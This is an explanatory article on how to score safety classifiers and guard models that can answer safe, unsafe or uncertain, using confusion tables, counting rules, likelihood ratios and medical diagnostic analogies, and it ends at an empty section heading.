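# Scoring safety classifiers that can answer safe, unsafe or uncertain

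## What a classifier with an uncertain option does

A safety classifier is a program that labels content safe or unsafe under a set of rules. Social networks run these programs on posts, and AI companies run them on the text entering and leaving a chatbot, where they are usually called guard models or guardrails. Some safety classifiers have a third output, uncertain, which sends the item to a human reviewer. This can prevent automatic mistakes on hard cases, but it also makes the classifier harder to score, because the usual error rates require every output to be either right or wrong.

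### From label to action

A safety classifier can check the user's prompt, the main model's reply, or both. The guard model in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) receives only the prompt and labels it before the main model generates anything. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives a reason to check both: a harmless request to an image generator can still produce an inappropriate picture, which a check on the prompt will not catch. OpenAI offers one downloadable classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard, for user messages, model replies and whole chats.

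On a social network, one piece of software labels a post and another acts on the label. Meta (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and an enforcement system that deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a review team. In the simplest arrangement with three outputs, the system allows what the classifier labels safe, blocks what it labels unsafe and queues uncertain items for a person to review. Wrongly labelling an item safe leaves harmful content up, while wrongly labelling it unsafe removes legitimate content. Labelling it uncertain takes up a reviewer's time and delays the decision until the reviewer makes it.

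The human route persists even where automation is growing fast. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) sets out a move towards AI-first enforcement and still reserves the most complex and high-impact decisions for people. (Complex or high-impact is not quite the same as uncertain. A classifier can be very sure about a case that a company would rather not leave to it.)

### The two-by-two table

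Scoring a classifier requires a true label for each item, safe or unsafe, that someone has established independently of the classifier. Two outputs and two true labels give four combinations, and a confusion matrix is a table that counts the items in each. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses the example of a spam filter, where spam that reaches the inbox is a false negative and a legitimate email in the spam folder is a false positive. In safety work, "positive" normally means unsafe.

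Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give real counts for two classifiers that looked for safety violations in the same 1,000 items. They call the classifiers judges. Judge A did this:

| Judge A's output | Truly unsafe | Truly safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 63 (true positives, TP) | 133 (false positives, FP) | 196 |
| Safe | 20 (false negatives, FN) | 784 (true negatives, TN) | 804 |
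| Total | 83 | 917 | 1,000 |

Four rates follow from the table.

- **Prevalence** is the share of items that are truly unsafe: 83 / 1,000, or 8.3%.
- **Miss rate** is the share of all truly unsafe items that the classifier labels safe: FN / (TP + FN) = 20 / 83, or 24%.
- **False-alarm rate** is the share of all truly safe items that the classifier labels unsafe: FP / (FP + TN) = 133 / 917, or 14.5%.
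- **Precision** is the share of items labelled unsafe that really are unsafe: TP / (TP + FP) = 63 / 196, or 32%.

The same errors can give very different percentages depending on the denominator. Judge A's 133 false alarms are 14.5% of the safe items and 68% of the items it labelled unsafe. Its 20 misses are 24% of the unsafe items and 2.5% of the items it labelled safe. All four percentages are correct, but a reader who doesn't know their denominators can get the wrong impression of the judge.

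The mix of safe and unsafe items also affects the rates differently. Miss rate and false-alarm rate each use only one column of the table, so adding more safe items of the same kind doesn't change either. Precision uses both columns, so it depends on the mix. If Judge A kept its miss rate and false-alarm rate on a test set that was half unsafe, its precision would rise from 32% to 84%.

### F1, and why it is still the usual score

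Published comparisons of guard models mostly boil the table down to one number, the F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of unsafe items that the classifier labels unsafe. With only two outputs, recall is 1 minus the miss rate. The formula reduces to

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

F1 does not include true negatives. For Judge A, it is 126 / 279, or 0.45. Judge B, the other classifier in the same test, caught 47 violations, missed 36 and raised 69 false alarms, for an F1 of 94 / 199, or 0.47. F1 ranks Judge B higher, although B missed 43% of the violations and A missed 24%. B raised about half as many false alarms, so a platform that gets many complaints about wrongful removals might sensibly choose it. But the trade-off F1 makes between the two kinds of error comes from its formula and the 8.3% prevalence of violations, not from a platform's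 decision about which error matters more. On a half-unsafe test set with the same error rates, the ranking would flip, with A at 0.80 and B at 0.69.

Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy instead, which is the average of recall and the share of safe items labelled safe. It puts A ahead, 0.81 to 0.75, and does not depend on prevalence. It weights a percentage point of misses and a percentage point of false alarms equally. That suits their purpose of comparing how often different AI models misbehave, but it may not suit a moderation team.

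Evaluations in 2025 and 2026 still commonly used F1 on two labels. Artificial Analysis ranked guard models by their average F1 over three public datasets, 7,232 prompts in all, after converting every answer into safe or unsafe. It also published recall and the share of safe content allowed, because F1 doesn't show where the errors come from. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) also uses F1 to score four public guard models. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) introduces a third label, "controversial", but converts it to safe or unsafe before computing F1.

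Converting a classifier's output to two labels discards information about how confident it was. *DARWIN* (2026) lists the conversion rule for each of the six guard models it tests. For Google's ShieldGemma, the rule compares the probability of "Yes, this breaks the policy" with the probability of "No" and picks the more probable answer, so a 51 to 49 split gives the same label as a 99 to 1 split.

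### Where an uncertain output comes from

That discarded margin is the raw material for the most common kind of uncertain output. Many classifiers produce a risk score between 0 and 1, and an ordinary two-way classifier applies a single cut-off to it. Two cut-offs make three outputs. Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, write the rule for a hate-speech detector with score s(x) for post x:

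- allow if s(x) is below the lower cut-off,
- flag if s(x) is above the upper cut-off,
- send to review otherwise.

Their cut-offs were 0.031 and 0.80. A post scoring 0.05 therefore goes to a person, even though the detector rates it very probably harmless, while a post scoring 0.85 is flagged automatically. The uncertain band is lopsided because they treated missed hate speech as the worse error.

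A variant sets one cut-off on confidence, meaning the larger of the two class probabilities, and sends everything below it to review. The same researchers tried this with a cut-off of 0.965. Since the two probabilities add up to 1, this is identical to using a pair of cut-offs at 0.035 and 0.965. A single cut-off forces the uncertain band to be symmetrical around 0.5, so it cannot account for one kind of error being worse than the other.

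Score-based rules miss some items that should be marked uncertain. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of classifiers that may decline to answer, distinguishes two reasons for declining: the item is ambiguous, or it is unlike anything in the training data. A classifier trained only to tell two classes apart generally doesn't measure how unfamiliar an item is. A post in unfamiliar slang can score 0.01 as easily as 0.5, and no reviewer sees it if it scores 0.01.

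The second route is to let the model pick the third answer itself. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) instruct a language model to answer a moderation question with one of four codes: no, yes, "inconclusive_evidence" or "inconclusive_definition". The first inconclusive code is for items with something missing, such as a video without its transcript, and the second is for gaps in the policy. The distinction is useful because a senior reviewer can settle the first kind of case, but someone has to amend the guidelines to settle the second. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard normally answers 0 or 1 under a policy that the user writes, and its *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) similarly advises adding "an escalation path for manual review" where the policy may be ambiguous.

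Schuster (2024), in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, calls the first design attached abstention, because the rule sits outside the predictor, and the second merged abstention. With attached abstention, an evaluator who has the scores can move the cut-off and measure how the errors and the size of the queue change. With a model that outputs "inconclusive" itself, similar control requires rewriting the prompt or retraining the model. Many real systems combine the two designs. Bachar and colleagues feed each inconclusive answer, together with the model's token probabilities and stated confidence, into a second model that estimates the chance that the first is right. A cut-off on that estimate determines which of these answers are escalated to a person.

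The remaining way to identify uncertain items is to look for disagreement. Several models can label the same item, with a split vote sending it to review. Hendrickx and colleagues trace this approach back to the 1990s. Alternatively, one model can label two versions of the same text. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues ran their detector on an English post and on a version of it that mixed Tamil and English. If both versions led to the same action, they kept it; otherwise, they sent the post to review. The comparison itself doesn't require a confidence score. However, agreement is weak evidence when the models share training data, because they may well share mistakes too.

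These methods do not all select the same items. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) tested signals for escalation on 142,658 online comments, each with the fraction of human raters who had flagged it as toxic. For the study's main model, one signal was best at finding comments on which people disagreed, and a different one was best at reducing the loss from wrong decisions. The label "uncertain" can therefore mean quite different things in two classifiers, even if each applies it to about a tenth of its items.

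### Why the two-by-two formulas stop working

Every item is either safe or unsafe, so an uncertain answer has no true label to match. As Schuster points out, an abstention is not one of the defined answers. It is neither right nor wrong when the classifier gives it, and what happens to the item depends on a person who reviews it later.

If a classifier blocks six of ten unsafe posts, allows one and sends three to review, its miss rate depends on how the three undecided posts are counted. The literal definition of the miss rate counts only the allowed post as a miss, which gives 1 in 10, or 10%. Leaving out the undecided posts gives 1 in 7, or 14%. Counting them as misses, because the classifier didn't stop them, gives 4 in 10, or 40%. Under the literal definition, the miss rate and recall no longer add up to 100%, because the classifier missed 10% of the posts and caught 60%.

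In the extreme case, a classifier answers uncertain every time. It never allows an unsafe item or blocks a safe one, so its miss rate and false-alarm rate are both zero. Its precision is undefined, since it is 0 divided by 0. The classifier saves no work, because every item still needs a human. Google warns of a similar problem with two labels, where a model that always answers "negative" is 99% accurate but useless if 1% of items are positive. That model's failure shows up in its miss rate, which is 100%, whereas neither error rate reveals the problem with the always-uncertain classifier.

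A classifier that always answers uncertain is easy to identify from its review rate, the share of items that it labels uncertain and sends to a human, which is 100%. Coverage, the share of items that a classifier decides automatically, gives the same information and is zero in this case.

Milder versions of the same effect are much easier to overlook. Suppose an operator moves the two cut-offs of an ordinary score-based classifier further apart. Some items that it used to allow or block now go to review, and no item moves the other way. The numbers of misses and false alarms can only fall or stay the same. Since the totals of truly unsafe and truly safe items have not changed, the same is true of both error rates, even though the model has not changed. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues therefore report three figures for each test: the share of hateful posts allowed, the share of non-hateful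 posts flagged, and the review rate.

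## Sorting the outputs and filling in the six-cell table

Those three figures come from a six-cell table that sets three outputs (safe, uncertain, unsafe) against two true labels. Filling it in is mostly counting. The harder job is to first separate answers of uncertain, which belong in the table, from crashes and garbled replies, which don't.

### Answers of uncertain and failures to answer

Medical researchers met this problem decades ago, since a blood test can come back borderline and a blood sample can also get lost. In *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results* (1987), Simel and colleagues proposed expanding the usual four-cell table to six and named three kinds of result that are neither positive nor negative:

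- An uninterpretable result comes from a test that fell short of the minimum standard for an adequate test.
- An intermediate result makes disease more likely than a negative result would, but less likely than a positive result would.
- An indeterminate result leaves the probability of disease where it was.

Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, treat indeterminate results as a subset of intermediate ones. An indeterminate result leaves the probability of disease unchanged, so it does lie between a result that raises the probability and one that lowers it.

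Simel and colleagues put all three kinds in a single uncertain row. Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, call an inconclusive result valid if the test worked but the answer was not clearly positive or negative, and invalid if the result is missing or nobody can interpret it. Repeating the test usually shows whether an inconclusive result is valid. A borderline hormone level should come back borderline again, whereas replacing a contaminated urine sample normally solves the problem. Shinkins and colleagues include only valid results in the table and report the invalid ones separately, with their causes.

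The same division works for safety classifiers. A score between the two cut-offs is a valid uncertain answer, and so is "inconclusive" from a model whose instructions offer that option. Timeouts, refusals to judge and replies the software cannot read are invalid outputs. They are not rare when a language model does the classifying. *aipsy-judge* (2026), which screened open models as judges of chatbot safety, got readable verdicts on only 22%, 47% and 56% of items from three of them, even with retries. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, ran one judge on 300 items and ended up with 245 usable items. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected 28,812 judgments, of which 4.6% were unreadable. Zhang left these out of the main analysis and found that handling them in other ways did not change the main conclusions.

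Such failures belong in a separate table of invalid outputs, not under uncertain, even though a person may end up reviewing the item. If they were counted as uncertain, an operator who saw the review rate rise from 8% to 12% could not tell whether the content had become harder or the server slower. A failed call may also never reach a person. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, which covers its Azure OpenAI service, a request still completes if the content filter is down or too slow, with an error message in the results to show that no filtering took place. The effect is the same as an answer of safe. The table should therefore record what the system did with each item.

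It should also record the true labels, because some failures depend on them. Shinkins and colleagues cite a study of CT scans for bladder cancer that left out five technical failures among 747 results, which was reasonable because the failures had nothing to do with the disease. Refusals to judge are a different matter. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, had GPT-5 classify 1,178 posts, each combining text and a picture, as one of five kinds of hate speech or none. They re-ran replies with formatting errors so as to separate these from real refusals. Their counts by type of post give this table:

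| GPT-5's response | Truly hateful | Truly not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused to judge | 152 | 109 | 261 |
| Gave a verdict | 310 | 607 | 917 |
| Total | 462 | 716 | 1,178 |

GPT-5 refused to judge 33% of the hateful posts and 15% of the harmless ones. Of the 109 harmless posts it refused, 108 contained text or a picture that was hateful on its own, such as a slur quoted in order to condemn it. Sun and colleagues excluded refusals from their accuracy figures. This hardly affects the results for the other eight models they tested, none of which refused more than four posts in this task, but for GPT-5 it lowers the hateful share of the test from 39% to 34%.

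Having copies of GPT-5 argue for and against each post before a final verdict cut its refusals from 261 to 77. A practical reason to keep refusals out of the uncertain row is that an engineer can often eliminate them, while a valid uncertain answer needs someone to look at the content.

Some replies that don't follow the requested format are hard to sort. For example, "I can't help with that" is a refusal, but "I can't tell without seeing the picture" is a considered answer. An evaluator should write the sorting rule before looking at the true labels, then count each item once, using its final output after any retries the live system would also make.

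### What makes a valid answer uncertain

All valid uncertain answers go in the same row of the table, but they have different causes, and sending an item to a reviewer does not fix every cause.

Often the item lacks context. A picture of an injury may break the rules if someone posted it to shock people, but not if it comes from a news report. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 2,166 cases of images with text, built around the published rules of platforms such as YouTube and TikTok. It calls a case underdetermined if a missing fact about its audience or purpose could change the outcome, and supplying that fact settles the case. Meta's *Community Standards* similarly have separate lists for content the company simply bans and content it needs more information or context to act on.

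Human reviewers can lack context too. A practitioner interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) said it is hard to decide correctly even under a solid policy, "because there's so much missing context". Standard review tools may not display everything relevant, and a reviewer who sees only the classifier's input may be no better able to decide than the classifier.

More context doesn't help to classify an item if the policy is unclear. Weng and colleagues gave four language models the same logs of AI agents' actions under a strict and a lenient version of one policy. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, depending on the model, almost all of them from unsafe to safe. The study deliberately included many ambiguous logs, so verdicts on ordinary content would probably change less. If a real policy doesn't specify how strict it is, reviewers can only guess at the right answer in such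 cases, and they may guess differently until somebody amends the policy.

*Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) proposes a way to spot these items by comparing the reasoning of several AI agents as well as their verdicts. If the agents understand a post in the same way but still disagree about what to do with it, a better model won't resolve the disagreement, and the operator has to choose which values take priority. If they understand it differently, better context or a better model might help.

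Other content is borderline. The facts are complete and the policy is clear, but the item lies close to the line, such as an insult that is almost severe enough to count as harassment. Running the classifier again doesn't help, for the same reason that repeating a borderline hormone test doesn't. The item needs a judgement call, ideally from more than one person.

Matching the remedy to the cause of the uncertainty seems to help. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes a method for groups of human raters. For each item, it measures how much of the uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the item and how much from disagreement between raters. Depending on the result, the raters then get either extra context or a chance to deliberate. In a simulation, this reduced both kinds of uncertainty on average, while giving every item the same remedy reduced one kind and increased the other.

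An operator can collect the causes by having reviewers tick a box for each item. Causes reported by the classifier itself are less reliable. Lu and colleagues tested whether ten models could tell underdetermined cases from decidable ones. The best model's F1 scores for the two groups averaged 64.5 out of 100, compared with about 50 for a coin toss. Some labels combine different causes. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* defines "controversial" as covering inputs whose classification could reasonably differ with the context or with the policy. Bachar and colleagues use two inconclusive codes to separate these causes.

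The uncertain row may also lack some of the most disputed items. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* warns that a model can be more confident where people disagree more, as with satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language. The model labels those posts safe or unsafe, so studying the queue will not reveal them.

### Classifier A

After setting aside the invalid outputs, the evaluator counts the items in each combination of output and true label. The running example is an invented classifier, A, which gave a valid output for each of 10,000 items. Of these, 500 are truly unsafe, so the prevalence is 5%.

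| Classifier A's output | Truly unsafe | Truly safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 380 | 95 | 475 |
| Uncertain | 90 | 760 | 850 |
| Safe | 30 | 8,645 | 8,675 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Each column of the table shows what happens to items with a given true label. Classifier A labels 76% of the unsafe items unsafe, sends 18% to review and labels 6% safe, so its miss rate is 6%. It labels 91% of the safe items safe, sends 8% to review and labels 1% unsafe, so its false-alarm rate is 1%.

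Each row shows how likely an item with that output is to be unsafe. Of the items that A labels unsafe, 80% are unsafe (380 of 475), compared with 10.6% of the items in the review queue (90 of 850) and 0.35% of the items labelled safe (30 of 8,675). The review rate is 8.5% (850 of 10,000), so coverage is 91.5%.

The 18% and the 10.6% are easy to mix up because both have the same 90 items in the numerator. An engineer needs the 18% to see how much of the harmful content the classifier leaves to people, while a team leader needs the 10.6% to see how often a reviewer will find something harmful.

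### The evidence in an uncertain answer

It would be natural to read "uncertain" as "no information", but for classifier A that would be a mistake. The likelihood ratio of an output measures the evidence it provides. It is the share of unsafe items that receive the output divided by the share of safe items that receive it. For A's uncertain answers, that is

0.18 / 0.08 = 2.25.

An unsafe item is 2.25 times as likely as a safe one to get an uncertain answer. Shinkins, in *The Evaluation and Expansion of Methodologies Relating to the Reporting and Analyses*, a doctoral thesis, gives the standard formula for updating a probability with this ratio:

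odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.

Before A runs, the odds that an item is unsafe are 500 to 9,500, or 1 to 19. An uncertain answer multiplies those odds by the ratio, 2.25, which makes them 2.25 to 19. That is a probability of 2.25 / 21.25, or 10.6%, which matches the table's uncertain row. The probability was 5% before the answer, so it rises slightly less than 2.25-fold.

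An uncertain answer is therefore weak evidence of harm here. The ratio is 76 for an answer of unsafe and about 0.07 for an answer of safe. By the definitions of Simel and colleagues, A's uncertain answers are intermediate, not indeterminate. They would be indeterminate if A sent the same share of unsafe and safe items to review, 8% of each. The ratio would then be 1, and 5% of the queue would be unsafe, as in the whole set. The ratio can also be below 1, if a classifier is uncertain about a larger share of the safe items than of the unsafe ones. An uncertain answer is then mild evidence of safety.

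This matters when the operator decides whether to show or hide posts awaiting review. A post in A's queue is about 30 times as likely to be unsafe as one that A labels safe. If queued posts stay visible until someone reviews them, the public can at first see 120 unsafe posts: the 30 that A missed and the 90 in the queue. Hiding the whole queue would keep those 90 from the public, but it would also delay 760 legitimate posts.

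Invalid outputs can also be evidence. In the test by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5's refusals have a likelihood ratio of 0.33 / 0.15, or about 2.2, almost the same as A's uncertain answers. A system that automatically let refused posts through would let through a batch with more hate speech than average.

### The queue at other prevalences

The share of unsafe items in the queue depends on the prevalence of unsafe content. Suppose that only this prevalence changes, and A still sends 18% of unsafe items and 8% of safe items to review.

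| Prevalence | Queue per 10,000 items | Unsafe items in the queue | Unsafe share of the queue | Share of unsafe labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,300 | 900 | 69% | 99% |
| 5% | 850 | 90 | 10.6% | 80% |
| 1% | 810 | 18 | 2.2% | 43% |

The likelihood ratio is 2.25 in every row. At 50% prevalence, the starting odds are 1 to 1, so the odds in the queue are 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%. At 1% prevalence, the starting odds are 1 to 99, so the odds in the queue are 2.25 to 99, a probability of 2.2%.

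A balanced benchmark, with as many unsafe items as safe ones, corresponds to the top row. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) reports results on such sets, which were balanced by repeatedly drawing items from the smaller class until the classes matched. Live content tends to resemble the lower rows. The real-world Taiwanese data behind the guard model in *TWGuard* (2026) were 7.2% unsafe, and at that prevalence about 15% of A's queue would be unsafe.

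Someone who planned a review team from the balanced figures would expect about two of every three items they review to be violations. At 1% prevalence, only one in 45 would be. Each violation would cost about 30 times as much to find as planned, and reviewers would spend most of their time clearing harmless posts, which calls for different training and quality checks. The plan would also overestimate the size of the queue, at 13% of all items instead of 8.1%.

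Balanced tests are still useful for estimating the miss rate. A random sample of 10,000 items at 1% prevalence contains only about 100 unsafe ones. A would miss about six of them, too few for a reliable estimate. A set with 5,000 different unsafe items gives a much more reliable one. Duplicates don't help, because they add no information about how the classifier treats unsafe posts in general. It is therefore sensible to estimate the rates by true label on a set with many unsafe items, then calculate the queue using the prevalence where the classifier will run.

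*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes a similar correction for chatbots. For each category of harmful request, such as self-harm, it multiplies the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common the category is in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. This can change the results considerably, because a 1% failure rate in a common category affects far more people than the same rate in a rare one.

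### When the rates do not carry over

All of this assumes that the classifier responds to unsafe items in live use as it did to unsafe items in the test, and likewise for safe items. The assumption fails if the items themselves are different. Medical researchers call this spectrum bias. Shinkins explains that the mix of disease severity among the patients in a study can considerably influence how well a test performs. Patients who see a general practitioner tend to have early-stage disease and vague symptoms, so a test that worked well on hospital patients may do worse on them.

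A test set can be harder or easier than live traffic. Its safe items may be deliberately tricky, while live traffic is largely holiday photos and football. If A answered uncertain for only 2% of live safe items, the likelihood ratio would be 9 instead of 2.25. At 5% prevalence, the queue would shrink to 280 items, of which 32% would be unsafe, three times the predicted share. But the builders of a test set may also remove hard items. Sun and colleagues discarded 2,593 of 8,438 candidate posts because their annotators reached no majority, and a classifier may well answer uncertain more often on posts like those.

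Whatever changes the prevalence can also change the items themselves. If a coordinated campaign doubles the share of hateful posts in a week and uses slang that is new to the classifier, the old 18% and 6% no longer apply to the unsafe column.

Some classifiers break the assumption by design. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) examined a rule that sets the cut-off at the current batch's average score, so it labels roughly half of every batch unsafe, whatever the batch contains. The rule caught only 49% to 53% of unsafe scenes when every scene in the batch was unsafe, and a larger share when unsafe scenes were rare. An operator who always sends the 850 most doubtful items in every 10,000 to review, because that is what the staff can handle, also breaks the assumption. With the queue size fixed, the 18% and the 8% cannot both stay the same when the prevalence changes.

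Retraining changes the rates as well. In *TWGuard*, a model trained on data with the natural 7.2% share of unsafe items raised fewer false alarms than one trained on balanced data, but also caught slightly fewer of the unsafe items. An operator who retrains a classifier to suit a new mix of content needs to fill in a new table.

The operator can check whether A's rates by true label still hold using only the live review rate. If they do, the review rate must lie between 8%, when everything is safe, and 18%, when everything is unsafe. In the example with the easier live content, A would send 2.8% of items to review. No prevalence could produce that figure at the old rates, so the operator would know the rates had changed before anyone labelled any live items.

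## Choosing how uncertain answers count in the error rates

By definition, Classifier A's miss rate of 6% and false-alarm rate of 1% count none of its 850 uncertain answers as errors. This makes A hard to compare with a two-way classifier, and a platform can't tell from the two rates what its users will see while posts wait in the queue. Evaluators therefore often score the uncertain answers too. The four common rules for doing so give A miss rates from 6% to 24% for the same answers.

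### The four rules

Let a, b and c be the numbers of truly unsafe items that a classifier labels unsafe, uncertain and safe. Let d, e and f be the same counts for truly safe items. Classifier A has a = 380, b = 90, c = 30, d = 95, e = 760 and f = 8,645.

- **Decided-only counting** drops uncertain items from the numerator and the denominator.
- **Strict counting** scores uncertain items as if the classifier had labelled them unsafe.
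- **Loose counting** scores them as if the classifier had labelled them safe.
- **Worst-case counting** scores every uncertain item as an error, so an unsafe one is a miss and a safe one is a false alarm. Medical researchers call this "intention to diagnose".

| Counting rule | Miss rate | Classifier A | False-alarm rate | Classifier A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided-only | c / (a + c) | 30 / 410 = 7.3% | d / (d + f) | 95 / 8,740 = 1.1% |
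| Strict | c / (a + b + c) | 30 / 500 = 6% | (d + e) / (d + e + f) | 855 / 9,500 = 9% |
| Loose | (b + c) / (a + b + c) | 120 / 500 = 24% | d / (d + e + f) | 95 / 9,500 = 1% |
| Worst-case | (b + c) / (a + b + c) | 120 / 500 = 24% | (d + e) / (d + e + f) | 855 / 9,500 = 9% |

Decided-only counting measures how well the classifier does on the items it labels safe or unsafe. Strict counting gives the error rates of a system that blocks everything uncertain, and loose counting gives those of a system that allows everything uncertain. These rates are accurate only if the system really does treat uncertain items that way, but they don't depend on guessing how the classifier would have labelled those items if forced to choose. Worst-case counting gives the highest value each error rate could reach, however the uncertain items turned out.

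The counting method also changes other scores. A's F1 is 0.86 with decided-only counting, 0.78 with loose, 0.52 with strict and 0.44 with worst-case. The same classifier could therefore have an F1 of 0.86 in one paper and 0.52 in another.

### What decided-only counting assumes

The 7.3% is A's miss rate on 410 of the 500 unsafe items in the test set, leaving out the 90 it called uncertain. People tend to read it as the miss rate on unsafe content in general, which is right only if the uncertain items are a random sample of the unsafe ones. In that case, A would also have missed 7.3% of the 90 if forced to decide, or about seven items. Adding the 30 it did miss gives about 37 out of 500, which is again 7.3%.

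*A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* (Ma, Suri and Chu, 2014) treats inconclusive medical results as missing data and states the condition formally. Among patients with the same true disease status, whether a result is missing must be independent of what the result would have been. Accidental contamination of a urine sample meets the condition because it has nothing to do with what the sample would have shown. The share of missing results may differ between sick and healthy patients, because the miss rate is calculated only from sick patients and the false-alarm rate only from healthy ones.

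A classifier with two cut-offs breaks this condition by design. It answers uncertain when an item's score falls between the cut-offs, and the same score would determine the label if the classifier had to choose one. If an engineer replaced A's two cut-offs with a single one between them, A might get 60 of the 90 uncertain unsafe items right and miss the other 30. Added to the 30 unsafe items A already missed, that makes 60 misses in 500. The forced-choice miss rate would then be 12%, compared with 7.3% when only decided items are counted.

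Stahlmann and colleagues describe the same problem in patients. People with intermediate results may have a disease that has not fully developed, so a study that drops them keeps only the clearly ill and the clearly healthy, and may overestimate the test's accuracy. Their review also covers several methods that define an inconclusive interval on a continuous scale and exclude the results inside it. This raises the accuracy figures, but they hold only for results outside the interval. The same is true of the decided-only rates that a moderation team publishes after setting two cut-offs.

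The condition is easier to defend for server timeouts that happen at random, but timeouts are invalid outputs, which the evaluator has already removed from the table.

Decided-only rates can also rise when the classifier makes no new errors. Suppose the operator raises A's upper cut-off, so that 100 unsafe items it used to block now go to review. A still labels the same 30 unsafe items safe, but its decided-only miss rate rises from 7.3% to 9.7% because those 30 misses are now out of 310 decided unsafe items rather than 410. Strict counting would leave the rate at 6%.

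### Why worst-case counting is a bound

Worst-case counting uses the miss rate from loose counting and the false-alarm rate from strict counting. No single fallback rule for A's uncertain items would produce both rates.

To see why, suppose a system blocks a share p of the uncertain items, picked at random, and allows the rest. Its error rates are

miss rate = 24% − 18p percentage points,

false-alarm rate = 1% + 8p percentage points.

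If p is 1, the system blocks every uncertain item, which gives the strict-counting rates of 6% for misses and 9% for false alarms. If p is 0, it allows every uncertain item, which gives the loose-counting rates of 24% and 1%. Tossing a coin for each item gives 15% and 5%. No value of p gives both a 24% miss rate and a 9% false-alarm rate, because the first requires p to be 0 and the second requires p to be 1. A system with both rates would have to tell the uncertain items apart perfectly and then allow all 90 unsafe ones and block all 760 safe ones.

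Reviewers who got every decision wrong would also produce the worst-case rates, which makes these rates useful as upper limits. However the queued items are decided, the system cannot end up allowing more than 24% of the unsafe items in this test set or blocking more than 9% of the safe ones, as long as the automatic decisions stand. If the reviewers were always right, only the classifier's own errors would remain, and the rates would be 6% and 1%, the same as under the basic definitions.

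After review, A's miss rate therefore lies between 6% and 24%, and its false alarm rate lies between 1% and 9%. It would be a mistake to quote either the highest or the lowest figures as a forecast.

### Inconclusive scans for bladder cancer

The choice of rule can matter even more with real data. Shinkins and colleagues work through a study of CT urography, a scan of the urinary tract, as a test for bladder cancer:

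| Scan result | Cancer present | Cancer absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 130 | 1 | 131 |
| Inconclusive | 10 | 101 | 111 |
| Negative | 8 | 497 | 505 |
| Total | 148 | 599 | 747 |

The test looks close to perfect with the inconclusive scans dropped. It misses 8 of 138 cancers (5.8%) and raises one false alarm among 498 healthy patients (0.2%). Its positive predictive value, the medical name for precision, is 130 of 131, or 99%.

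The study considered the scan as a replacement for flexible cystoscopy, in which a doctor looks inside the bladder with a thin camera. Patients with an inconclusive scan would still need a rigid cystoscopy, as would patients with a positive one. Shinkins and colleagues therefore count inconclusive scans as positive, which is strict counting. The miss rate hardly changes, at 8 of 148 (5.4%), but the false-alarm rate rises to 102 of 599 (17%), and the positive predictive value falls from 99% to 58% (140 of 242). A hospital that planned on the 99% figure would expect almost everyone it sent for rigid cystoscopy to have cancer, but about four in ten would not.

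In this study, an inconclusive scan is mild evidence against cancer. Only 9% of the patients with one had the disease, compared with 20% of all the patients. Strict counting still treats these scans as positive because the patients will get the same procedure as patients with a positive scan.

If the hospital sent those 111 patients home instead, loose counting would be right. The positive predictive value would go back up to 99%, and the miss rate would rise to 18 of 148, or 12%.

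Researchers have even more choice when a test has several grades of result. Shinkins and colleagues cite a study of MRI scans for torn knee cartilage that used a five-point scale. The scans' specificity, the share of healthy patients who got a negative result, was 94% or 47% depending on which grades the researchers counted as positive.

The same thing happens with heart scans. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography* (2025) covers candidates for heart valve replacement, and 78 of the 285 blood vessels examined could not be evaluated. Excluding these vessels gave a positive predictive value of 56%, and including them gave 27%. The negative predictive value was 95% either way. This fits strict counting, which adds to the positive results and doesn't change the negative ones.

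### Test yield and effectiveness

Some researchers drop the inconclusive results but also report the test yield as a warning. Test yield is the share of valid results that are either positive or negative. For CT urography, it is 636 of 747, or 85%. For a safety classifier, test yield is the same as coverage, so A's is 91.5%.

Effectiveness is the number of correct results divided by all valid results, inconclusive ones included. CT urography gave 627 correct results. That is 99% of the decided ones, the figure usually called accuracy, but only 84% of them all. A's accuracy on the items it decides is 98.6%, and its effectiveness is 90.3%. The two are linked by a simple formula:

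effectiveness = test yield × accuracy on decided items.

An advantage of effectiveness is that a classifier cannot raise it by declining to answer, because an uncertain answer adds to the denominator and never to the numerator. But like ordinary accuracy, it is misleadingly high for a classifier that labels everything safe when unsafe content is rare. Such a classifier would have an effectiveness of 95% on A's test set, higher than A's own.

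Shinkins and colleagues have a more practical objection to relying on an extra statistic. Readers may not know how to interpret it and may look only at the familiar accuracy figures. Studies that pool earlier results usually take only those figures too, so they omit the warning that the extra statistic gives. Even a reader who sees a coverage of 91.5% next to a miss rate of 7.3% still has to work out that the miss rate excludes 90 unsafe items.

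### The dispute over heart scans

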